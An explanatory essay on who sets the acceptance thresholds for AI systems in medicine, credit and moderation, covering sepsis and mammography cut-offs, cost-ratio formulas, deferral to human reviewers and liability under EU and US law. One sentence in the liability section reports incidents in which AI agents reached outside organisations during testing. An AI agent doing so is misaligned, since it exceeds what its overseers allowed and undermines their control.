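# Who sets the acceptance threshold when AI and humans share decisions

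## What is an acceptance threshold, and who takes part in setting it?

An acceptance threshold is the level at which an AI system, or one of its outputs, counts as good enough to use. Hospitals, banks, carmakers and online platforms all use these thresholds, because many of their systems produce a score when the job requires a yes or a no. Someone has to decide how high the score must be before a bank approves a loan or a platform removes a post, and how well the whole system must perform before anyone uses it. The people who make these decisions are often not the ones who have to answer for a bad result, and the person harmed by it may be a third person.

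Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that kills fewer patients when treatment starts early. Epic, a US company that sells electronic health records, supplies hospitals with a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score reaches the hospital's cut-off, an alert appears on the clinician's screen. Epic recommended a cut-off of 25 for a first evaluation, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). At that cut-off, a patient whose score climbed to 24 and stayed there through the night would trigger no alert. The doctor on duty might see other patients first, and this patient could be in shock by morning.

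Epic proposed the threshold of 25, but each health system sets its own, so formally the hospital chose it. The doctor, who may have had no say, is the person the family will question first about the missing alert. Tuttle and colleagues ran the model silently across 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. At a threshold of 25, it flagged 62% of sepsis cases ahead of time, with about six false alerts for every true one. A lower threshold would catch some of the other 38%, but it would also send staff to many more patients without sepsis.

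Epic also could not ship one cut-off that suits every hospital. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) calculated the cut-off that would catch 60% of cases at each of four US health systems. It was 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 in Oregon, 35 at a Cleveland hospital and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. Each site had tuned the model on its own records, so the same score does not mean quite the same thing at different sites. A hospital that copies another's cut-off therefore ends up with a miss rate that nobody chose.

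### Release standards and operating cut-offs

"Threshold" has two meanings here. A release standard is the performance a system must show before anyone puts it into use. An operating cut-off, such as Epic's 25, is the score above which the running system acts, flags a case or refers it to a person.

Setting a release standard means deciding how much harm is tolerable, and in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue that measurement cannot settle that question. Their example is software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. If it replaces yearly check-ups by a dermatologist, it should outperform dermatologists, but a lower standard may be enough if it only supports family doctors. The choice of measure matters as much, because melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program which always answers "no melanoma" could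 score close to 99.8% accuracy. The EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems without giving a figure, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the technical standards now in preparation to leave the hard choices to the companies that build the systems. The requirement does not apply yet, because an amendment postponed it to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026).

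A system can meet its release standard and still run at a bad threshold because of how people measure performance. Sensitivity (the share of true cases the system catches) and specificity (the share of healthy people it does not flag) both change whenever the threshold moves. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, therefore argue that the threshold is not part of the model, and that a model has no single sensitivity. Another common measure, the AUC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sick person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. An excellent AUC means that the scores rank patients well, but it doesn't show where to set the threshold. Any choice of threshold implies a judgement about how many false alarms are worth accepting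 to avoid one missed case.

In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and women with suspicious images are recalled for more tests. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested Google's mammogram-reading software on past screens of 115,973 women. They had decided in advance that the AI's sensitivity and specificity could each be at most five percentage points below the first human reader's. The AI easily met this requirement, catching 54.1% of cancers, including ones that surfaced up to 39 months later, while the first reader caught 43.7%. The team then ran the software at 12 screening sites without letting it influence anyone's care. Its AUC, a measure of how well it distinguishes women with cancer from those without, stayed at 0.98. Yet the AI would have recalled 11.3%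 of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for human first readers.

The team had chosen the cut-off using images from around 2016, and by 2023 the machines, the readers and the mix of patients had all changed. After two weeks the team moved the cut-off, and the AI's recall rate fell to 6.7% at one service and 10% at the other. The team wanted the AI to stay within two percentage points of the first reader, who by then recalled 4.7% at both services, so only the service at 6.7% met this aim.

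Sometimes a new cut-off solves only part of the problem. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial program, already cleared for sale in Europe, on images from three makes of machine in a Swiss screening programme. The best single cut-off was 23 out of 100, while the best cut-offs for the individual machines were 16, 30 and 37. At 23, the program missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips machine, and at that machine's own best cut-off it still missed eight. Blum and colleagues conclude that some machines may have to be used without the AI, which is a decision for whoever sets the release standard.

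The two thresholds can also conflict. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* reports that researchers aimed for 80% sensitivity in an emergency-department alert. An earlier attempt had produced so many false alarms that clinicians stopped paying attention, so the researchers chose a cut-off that would produce fewer and accepted 76% sensitivity.

### Ways of sharing a decision

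Where the acceptance threshold sits and how much it matters depend on how the person and the AI divide the work. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies the person's role by what happens if they do nothing. If the process stops, the person is a "gate". If it continues and the person can only intervene, the person is a "switch".

Most often the AI advises and a person decides. A judge who reads a risk score before ruling on parole is a gate, because there is no ruling without the judge. The operating cut-off determines what the person deciding sees, such as which scans carry a warning mark. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) notes a weakness in this arrangement, that the person has to tell good advice from bad. Some operators do this with their own cut-off. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) describes, as one habit, accepting the advice when the AI's confidence passes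 a preset level and ignoring it otherwise, with a higher level for an all-clear than for a warning.

The sepsis alert works as advice only for patients who reach the cut-off. For patients below it, the doctor gets nothing to accept or reject. Baum and Laux therefore treat an early-warning system in intensive care as a switch arrangement, in which the system sorts patients by default and the clinician corrects it.

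In other settings the AI settles the easy cases and refers the hard ones to a person. This takes two cut-offs, which *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) sets out to tune. Scores below the lower cut-off count as a no, scores above the upper one count as a yes, and everything in between goes to a human. Moving the cut-offs further apart leaves the machine fewer chances to err but gives people more work. *READY or Not* (2026) warns that the share of cases referred does not show whether a deployment is acceptable, because it leaves out what happens to those cases. The share would be the same even if nobody had time to review them.

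The AI may also act on its own while somebody supervises. Baum and Laux see a difference in kind between "the system goes ahead if you approve" and "the system goes ahead unless you object", because the first makes the system wait for the person, while the second only lets the person stop it. Programmers seem to feel a difference as well. In the survey behind *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), those who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let an AI carry it out (the odds fell by about 18%), but accountability had no clear link to whether they would let it go ahead without their sign-off. Under supervision, the operating cut-off determines when the system acts, and often when it calls for help. The release standard matters more here than when the AI only advises, since every output takes effect unless somebody catches it. Nobody can do that with emergency braking, where the driver's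 only influence is to adjust the sensitivity beforehand, if the manufacturer allows it.

Finally, a person may review the results afterwards, using daily logs or a weekly audit. The threshold then depends partly on which cases the reviewer opens and how bad the figures must look before anything changes. Google's mammogram team worked this way when it checked recall rates after two weeks. Such a correction can affect only later patients.

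Real products mix these forms. A car may ask the driver to confirm each lane change but reroute around traffic without asking, so the question of who decides has to be answered separately for each function.

How AI and humans share decisions also affects the standard a system must meet before release. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* suggests, purely as an illustration, that 60–70% accuracy might be enough for drafts that a clinician always reviews, and 75–85% for a tool that finds evidence for a clinician. That is reasonable if the clinician actually checks the output, but an operator who approves everything by reflex still formally counts as a safeguard. A developer who counts on human review can also release a weaker system and leave the operator to find its mistakes.

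### The parties and their three roles

The developer, or "provider" in EU law, is the organisation that builds the AI system. The deployer, such as a hospital, bank or fleet company, puts the system to use. The operator, such as a doctor, driver or content moderator, supervises the system or makes the final decision. An affected person, such as a patient, borrower or pedestrian, bears the outcome without controlling the system. Regulators set legal limits and can ask for proof, sometimes as a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. "User" is a looser term for anyone the system should serve. For the sepsis alert, the users are both the doctor who reads it and the patient.

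These parties divide three roles among them: choosing the threshold, answering for the result and bearing the harm.

One party rarely sets the threshold alone. In the hospital programme that *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes, the clinical team chooses the threshold after seeing how many alerts each option would produce and how many cases it would catch. This requires local data and people who can analyse it. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without any local validation. In those places, the developer's suggested threshold is likely to stay in place, regardless of the hospital's formal powers.

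Before any threshold is set, the developer also chooses the target variable, the measurable outcome that the model learns to predict. This outcome may differ from what users care about. Epic's model learned to predict a moment at which a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient's condition had worsened by a set amount. A patient with sepsis whom no clinician suspected of having it would not count as a case, and changing the threshold would not fix that.

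Answering for the result, or accountability, means having to explain an outcome and bear consequences for it, in law, before a regulator or in reputation. Liability is the narrower legal duty to pay for harm, either for fault (negligence) or without proof of fault (strict liability). *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the AI Act already splits the duty of human oversight. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must assign competent people to do so. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated who is responsible for dealing with AI risks, and developers of general-purpose AI came out highest. One respondent's reason was that developers decide critical parameters such as default settings. These ratings concern who ought to act on the risks, so they do not settle who must pay for harm.

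Bearing the harm counts as a separate role because the people harmed often have no say in the decision. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's method of ethical risk analysis involves identifying who decides on a risk, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025) applies this method to blockchain software and highlights the party that decides and benefits without being exposed, a position that encourages risk-taking and weakens accountability. A developer who sells a tool and suggests its cut-off but never meets the patient is in a similar position, unless lawsuits or lost customers expose the developer to some of the harm.

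The table shows who usually fills each role in five fields. In credit, unlike the other four, the lender routinely sets the cut-off rather than the developer of the score. A hospital can also set its own cut-off, but it often starts from the developer's number.

| Field | Who usually chooses the threshold | Who usually answers for the result | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles | Developer | Driver, if the car needs supervision; otherwise the developer or fleet company | Passengers and other road users |
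| Credit scoring | Lender (the deployer) | Lender | Applicants who are wrongly refused, and borrowers who cannot repay |
| Content moderation | Platform, often developer and deployer in one | Platform | People who lose posts or accounts, and people who see harmful posts |
| Clinical tools | Developer sets the release standard and suggests a cut-off; the hospital may change it | Doctor and hospital | Patients |
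| General-purpose assistants and agents | Developer, with some settings left to the deployer | The person or firm that relies on the output | That person or firm, and third parties |

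## How does a threshold express somebody's costs?

A short formula links an operating cut-off to the number of false alarms that one missed case is worth.

Suppose a model puts a patient's probability of sepsis at p. If the system flags the patient, the possible mistake is a false alarm (a "false positive"), which has probability 1 − p and costs C_FP. If the system stays silent, the possible mistake is a miss (a "false negative"), which has probability p and costs C_FN. Flagging then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and silence has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The two are equal when

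p = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

and above that probability it is cheaper to flag. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a general version in which correct decisions can have costs too. The costs need not be money, and Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. It can also be right to act on something improbable, such as refusing a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

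Only the ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm matters, so anyone can work backwards from a cut-off to the ratio it implies. A cut-off of 0.02 treats one miss as equal to 49 false alarms, and a cut-off of 0.20 treats it as equal to four. At 0.5 the two mistakes cost the same, as *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) states. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy and so use 0.5 implicitly. A developer who keeps that default therefore treats the two mistakes as equally costly, even without having thought about costs.

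The costs behind a threshold are usually those of the organisation using it, as in Elkan's card-payment example. The bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% on a legitimate one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs it $20, because that annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, because that may prevent more fraud. On these figures the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, and a $1,000 payment at about 4%. The calculation includes what the customer's annoyance costs the bank but not what the refusal costs the customer, which might be more than $20 for someone stranded at a petrol station. scikit-learn, a free software library for machine learning, includes a tool that searches for the cut-off with the lowest "business cost", and the person running it supplies the costs.

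### When the vendor feels only part of the harm

In an invented example, a false alarm from a hospital tool does patients 1 unit of harm and a miss does 49, so the best cut-off for them is 1/50, or 0.02. A false alarm also does the vendor 1 unit of harm, because irritated doctors complain and hospitals cancel contracts. A miss does the vendor only 4 units of harm, perhaps because few families trace a death back to a missing alert. The vendor's preferred cut-off is therefore 1/5, or 0.20.

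The choice between a 2% and a 20% cut-off affects only patients whose risk lies between the two. Suppose 1,000 such patients have an average risk of 8%, so 80 are ill and 920 are not.

| | Leave all 1,000 unflagged | Flag all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to patients | 80 × 49 = 3,920 | 920 × 1 = 920 |
| Cost the vendor feels | 80 × 4 = 320 | 920 × 1 = 920 |

The vendor leaves them unflagged, which saves it 600 and costs patients 3,000. The vendor may have an excellent model and may have made no statistical error.

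The example assumes that flagging an ill patient prevents all the harm of a miss. If treatment prevented only half of that harm, the patients' cut-off would rise to about 0.04, but flagging this group would still be much better for them than not flagging it.

The distortion arises when a vendor bears a larger share of one cost than of the other. A vendor that bore a tenth of both would still choose 0.02, although it would have little reason to pay for a better model. A vendor that bore the full cost of each miss but only a fifth of the cost of each false alarm would err in the opposite direction, choosing about 0.004, and doctors would get more alerts than they could handle.

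Making the vendor liable for missed cases is one way to raise its figure of 4. The figure would have to reach 11.5 before the vendor saw flagging the whole group as no worse than flagging no one. Even then, its cut-off for individual patients would be 8%, so it would not flag those with a risk between 2% and 8%.

### Why the score must be a real probability

This arithmetic assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match the actual risk. About 8% of the patients who score 0.08, for example, should turn out to be ill. A cost-based cut-off needs calibrated probabilities, and *To do or not to do* (2021) warns that scores that only rank cases are not enough. If a model's scores are half the true risk, a hospital that sets its cut-off at 0.02 acts only when the true risk reaches 4%. It then counts a miss as equal to 24 false alarms instead of the 49 it intended.

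Neither good ranking nor calibration guarantees the other. Elkan gives the example of naive Bayes classifiers, simple models that tend to put cases in the right order but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a way of grouping cases, and its weakest form puts all cases in one group. A model that gave every patient the hospital's average risk would be calibrated in this weakest sense but useless for finding the sick ones.

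Calibration also affects who can change a cut-off. Calibrating a model at a single point is enough for one fixed cut-off, but *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) cautions that such a model may be "wildly unreliable" at other scores. A hospital that bought a model calibrated only at the vendor's cut-off of 0.20 would have the formal right to lower the cut-off to 0.02 but no sound basis for doing so. If the developer calibrates the model across the whole range of scores, each hospital can derive a cut-off from its own costs. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, describes it as a great advantage that the developer needs to do this only once.

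Setting the cut-off once works only while the patients stay similar. Elkan shows how to correct a predicted probability when the condition becomes rarer or more common and nothing else changes. For example, a patient with a predicted risk of 3% in a hospital where 10% of patients have the condition would have a risk of about 1.4% in a hospital where 5% do. With a cut-off of 2%, the first hospital should flag this patient and the second should not, even though they agree on the costs.

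### Adding the option to ask a person

A system that can refer a case to a person has a third choice, with its own cost. In the rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970, every error costs 1 and every referral costs a fixed amount c. The system refers a case when the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds c. For a yes-or-no question, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the cut-offs as c and 1 − c, so if c is 0.2, the system refers cases where the probability of "yes" is between 0.2 and 0.8. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case.

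In the hospital example, suppose a review costs 0.5 and the reviewing doctor is always right. Referring all 1,000 patients then costs 500, which is less than the cost to patients of flagging everybody (920) or nobody (3,920). The vendor still prefers flagging nobody, which costs it 320, if it has to pay for the reviews. If the hospital pays, referral costs the vendor nothing, so the vendor's best policy is to refer everybody.

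Reviewers make mistakes, and Chow's fixed cost can't reflect that some cases are harder for them than others. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) already accounted for the reliability of a second opinion, in this case a medical test. A doctor can withhold treatment, treat, or order the test first, and the two thresholds between these options depend on how reliable and how risky the test is.

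Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) applied a similar idea to human reviewers in *Predict Responsibly*, calling it "learning to defer". Their system compares its own expected error on a case with the person's. A rule like Chow's is the special case in which the person's expected error is constant. In their example, a model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. An ordinary referral rule would pass these cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer even when its confidence is low. If the doctor is biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should refer that group less often.

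Somebody, usually the developer, has to estimate how often the person errs. The method in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) learns the model and the referral rule from samples of an expert's decisions. Madras and colleagues suggest that developers who lack data on a particular person could pool decisions from many people. A hospital whose doctors differ from the people in that pool would then have a referral rule fitted to other people's mistakes.

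Nalisnick and colleagues found a limit that better data on doctors would not remove. The ideal rule refers a case when the person is more likely to be right than the model, but people are often worth asking because they have information the system lacks. Two patients may have identical records, but the doctor sees at once that one of them looks grey and confused. The system can use only the doctor's average accuracy over patients with such records, so it will sometimes keep a case that the doctor would have got right.

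The cost of a referral also changes from hour to hour because reviewers have limited time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) therefore makes the cost depend on the current state of the system. A case worth a doctor's attention on a quiet morning may not be worth it when forty others are waiting, so a fixed referral band will sometimes be wrong.

### How people respond to a flag

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, study what happens when people treat a system's output as the default as well as information. In their model, an algorithm recommends either a safe option, such as jailing a defendant or ordering a test, or a risky one, such as release or no test. The designer and the human decision-maker agree on the cost of each mistake, but the decision-maker suffers an extra personal loss for a mistake that went against the recommendation.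 For example, a judge who releases a defendant who then commits a crime will be in more trouble if the algorithm had advised against release.

The extra loss shifts the person's own cut-off. With patients' costs of 49 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, a doctor should act when the risk, judged from everything the doctor knows, exceeds 2%. If a miss feels twice as bad after the doctor has overruled a flag, the cut-off for flagged patients drops to about 1%. If a false alarm feels twice as bad after the system has given the all-clear, the cut-off for those patients rises to about 4%. In both cases the doctor follows the system too closely and gives too little weight to what they noticed at the bedside.

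McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can be worse than none when people are very reluctant to contradict the algorithm and it has much less information than they do.

The best threshold for giving advice also differs from the best threshold for deciding. In the paper's simplest example, the person and the algorithm each see a different number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the outcome is bad if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. If a miss costs 49 times as much as a false alarm, an algorithm that decides alone should choose the safe option whenever its number exceeds 0.02. An algorithm that only advises should recommend the safe option when its number exceeds 0.5, whatever the costs. Recommending the safe option in 98% of cases would give the person almost no information, and the person already takes the costs into account.

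If people follow the safe recommendation too readily, the algorithm should give it less often, so its cut-off should move above 0.5. McLaughlin and Spiess prove this more generally for small amounts of over-following, under some technical assumptions. They also recommend that the algorithm give a neutral "don't know" in middling cases. If people feel no pressure from the neutral answer, some version of this design does at least as well as the better of the person alone and the machine alone.

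These results come from a model, and experiments are needed to show how much real doctors or judges over-rely on recommendations. McLaughlin and Spiess cite some experiments consistent with the model, including studies in which people followed an algorithm's advice more closely when they saw it before forming their own view. They also cite Alex Albright's work on bail decisions, which found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks.

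McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the designer and decision-maker agree on the costs, which isn't true for the vendor with the cut-off of 0.20. They note that when the two disagree, over-following may improve decisions, judged by the designer's costs, because it pulls people towards the action the designer prefers. But if doctors read the absence of an alert from the vendor's tool as an all-clear, over-following leads them to overlook patients they would otherwise have treated.

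### When is a system ready for release?

The same calculation works for a release standard. Releasing a system that turns out worse than current practice does harm, and so does holding back a better one. If the first mistake costs E and the second costs W, release makes sense once the probability that the system is better exceeds E / (E + W). Suppose a bad release costs patients 9 and a needless delay costs them 1. Patients would then want to be 90% sure that the system is better. A developer that bears only 3 of the 9, and would lose sales worth 3 by waiting, would need to be only 50% sure.

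A developer can also be too cautious. If it had to pay for all 9 and would lose only 0.5 by waiting, it would set its threshold at about 95%. People who would have benefited from an unreleased product rarely know it, and they have nobody to sue.

Gathering more evidence first is a middle option between release and delay, similar to referral. A silent trial like the British mammogram team's takes time but can reveal a problem before it harms any patient.

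The weak point in this calculation is the probability. A hospital can check thousands of sepsis predictions against what happened to the patients. A developer releases few systems, each different from the last, so it has no comparable record for checking a claim to be 90% sure.

### Can the developer report a probability and leave the choice to others?

Philosophers of science argued about this in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, started from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so the scientist has to decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Before the first atomic bomb test,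 the Manhattan Project scientists accepted the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would follow. Rudner wondered what probability they had required, and whether anyone had put the question that way.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, concluded that scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis and let each user decide, or else make a separate decision for each use. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. The evidence might be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children, and who will get the vaccine is not part of the hypothesis. If the scientist makes a single decision to accept or reject it, that decision may be wrong for either the physician or the vet. Applying the strictest standard to every use doesn't help, because it is too strict for the less demanding ones.

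Rudner had anticipated the first option. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, which again requires judging the evidence sufficient. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest against his own view. He also admitted "great practical difficulties".

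A calibrated risk score with an adjustable cut-off comes close to what Jeffrey wanted. The developer supplies the probability, and a hospital with plenty of nurses can act at a lower predicted risk than one with few. Jeffrey's reply is persuasive here, as long as the hospital chooses the cut-off itself rather than just keeping the vendor's default.

The reply works less well when nobody has time to use the probability. In emergency braking, for example, the manufacturer has to fix a cut-off in advance. A developer must also decide whether to release a product, and cannot leave that decision to customers who have not yet seen it. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that even a doctor who receives only a score may read a high number as a recommendation to test. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* makes a related case about scientists who advise governments. Steele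 accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument, but concludes that advisers must still make value judgements for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate results.

Jeffrey's second option, a separate decision for each use, suits products better. A vendor could ship different defaults for an intensive care unit and a general ward, or ship no default and have each hospital enter its own costs. Hospitals without the staff to estimate those costs would probably ask the vendor for a number, so the vendor would again make the value judgement.

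Rudner didn't think scientists could avoid such judgements, so he wanted them to state precisely which ones they were making. A vendor could easily do this for a default cut-off. Next to the 0.20, it would print that this setting weights one missed patient the same as four false alarms. A hospital that considers one missed patient as bad as 49 false alarms would then know to move the cut-off to 0.02.

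## Who answers when a shared decision goes wrong?

Suppose that the hospital in the invented example kept the vendor's cut-off of 0.20, and that a patient with a 10% risk of sepsis died after the doctor on duty received no alert. The family could sue the vendor, the hospital or the doctor. A regulator could investigate the vendor, a medical board could discipline the doctor, and the local paper could blame any of the three. Each of these routes has its own test for responsibility, and they tend to lead to different people being held responsible.

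### What a claimant has to prove

In a negligence claim, the family must prove that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused the harm. The claim is easiest to make against the doctor, because the duty is obvious and the hospital's records show what the doctor did and when. The hospital usually pays, since most legal systems make employers liable for their staff's negligence at work.

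American courts often describe reasonable care with Judge Learned Hand's formula. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less (B) than the probability of the harm times the size of the loss (P × L). Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the formula to people who supervise AI. It also fits the choice of a cut-off. Flagging the 1,000 patients in the invented example cost 920 and avoided losses of 3,920, so leaving them unflagged fails the test. The vendor bore only 320 of those losses, but L is the patients' loss, so in principle negligence law corrects the vendor's distorted costs. In practice, the family must first learn that there was a cut-off, obtain the figures behind it, and show that a lower one would have led to treatment in time.

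Htin doubts that the formula works well for AI. If a hospital buys a tool because it detects tumours that doctors cannot see, no doctor can check its output by eye, and the burden B "approaches infinity". Developers cannot inspect a neural network line by line either. Courts may therefore reason backwards from the accident and assume that somebody was careless. The problem seems smaller for thresholds than for a model's inner workings, because a court can estimate the cost of a lower cut-off or a two-week silent trial.

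Product liability is the more direct route to the developer. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. That can still be difficult. In the United States, the claimant often has to show that a safer design was feasible, and courts disagree about whether software is a "product".

The EU is about to make this route easier. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. Htin describes a further presumption for cases in which technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to explain how the AI caused the harm. This presumption is narrower than Htin suggests, since the victim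 must also show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company can rebut the presumption.

If a defective product and someone else's mistake together cause an injury, the directive still makes the manufacturer liable to the victim for the whole loss. The vendor could not pay the family less by showing that the doctor was also careless, although it might later recover part of the money from the doctor or hospital. The victim's own carelessness can reduce the payment, so a driver who is hurt while failing to supervise a defective car may receive less than a pedestrian hit by the same car. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so someone wrongly refused a loan would need a different legal claim.

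The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims, including against deployers. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, which leaves such claims to each country's own law. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that some members of the European Parliament now want new liability rules, after incidents in which AI agents reached outside organisations during testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has said the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of such agents.

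Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still establish liability, and defendants may still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or point to another person's fault. A vendor can therefore still argue that the doctor should have noticed the patient.

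| Route | Whom it reaches most easily | What the claimant or authority must show |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The operator, and the employer who pays | A lack of reasonable care that caused harm |
| Product liability | The developer or manufacturer | A defect that caused harm |
| Statutory duties | The developer or deployer, depending on the law | A breach, often without any injury |
| Criminal prosecution | An identifiable individual | A crime, beyond reasonable doubt |
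| Professional discipline | Licensed operators such as doctors and pilots | Conduct below the profession's standard |
| Public blame | Whoever was visibly in charge | Nothing |

Victims can normally get money only through negligence and product liability claims. Professional discipline doesn't apply to most developers, because software engineers rarely need a licence they could lose.

### How the EU AI Act divides the work

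The AI Act sets duties that apply before anyone gets hurt. Under *Article 9* in the European Commission's published text, the provider of a high-risk system must identify the foreseeable risks and reduce them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't define how much risk is acceptable, or to whom. Because the duty falls on the provider, it makes the first judgement. Before release, the provider must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has already defined and that suit the system's purpose.

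While the law was still a draft, *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the Commission's version of this approach unworkable and asked for cost–benefit considerations, more stakeholder involvement and guidance from regulators. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes to read "acceptable" through a principle from British safety law, under which a company must keep reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. This would give courts a definite test to apply, though the provider would still make the first estimate of costs.

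*Article 15* requires the provider to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. A hospital could then hold the vendor to that figure. But if the vendor measured accuracy at its own cut-off, the hospital would learn little about the system's accuracy at a different one.

*Article 14* requires AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The design must also enable these people to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of that bias. A nurse with forty alerts to review may know about automation bias and still only have time to click "accept".

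The deployer is responsible for the nurse's working conditions. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A hospital that wants a cut-off of 0.02 would have to check whether the vendor's instructions allow it. Deployers must tell patients and borrowers that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, but these articles give those people no part in judging what risk is acceptable.

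For most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including employment and education, the provider also checks its own compliance. *Article 43* prescribes "internal control" for these uses, with no outside assessor, and *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment* reports that this is still the general rule after the 2026 amendment. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor. Medical devices and other regulated products follow their own product law, which often requires an outside assessor too.

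Under the amended *Article 113*, these postponed duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. From then on, regulators will be able to fine a provider or deployer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The victim doesn't receive the fine, but a breach can help them in court, because the Product Liability Directive requires judges to presume a defect when a product violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. A claimant cannot use a breach of Article 9 in this way until the high-risk duties apply.

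### The moral crumple zone

People often assign blame long before a court does. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure they could barely control, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct gauge for the water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Newspapers reported "human error".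 A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but it also wrote that the equipment was good enough that, without human failures, the accident would have stayed minor. The pipe had caused trouble for weeks, and the managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the plane stalled. At extreme angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so the warning came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, but Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and was beginning to replace the sensors. It had not yet replaced the ones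 on this plane.

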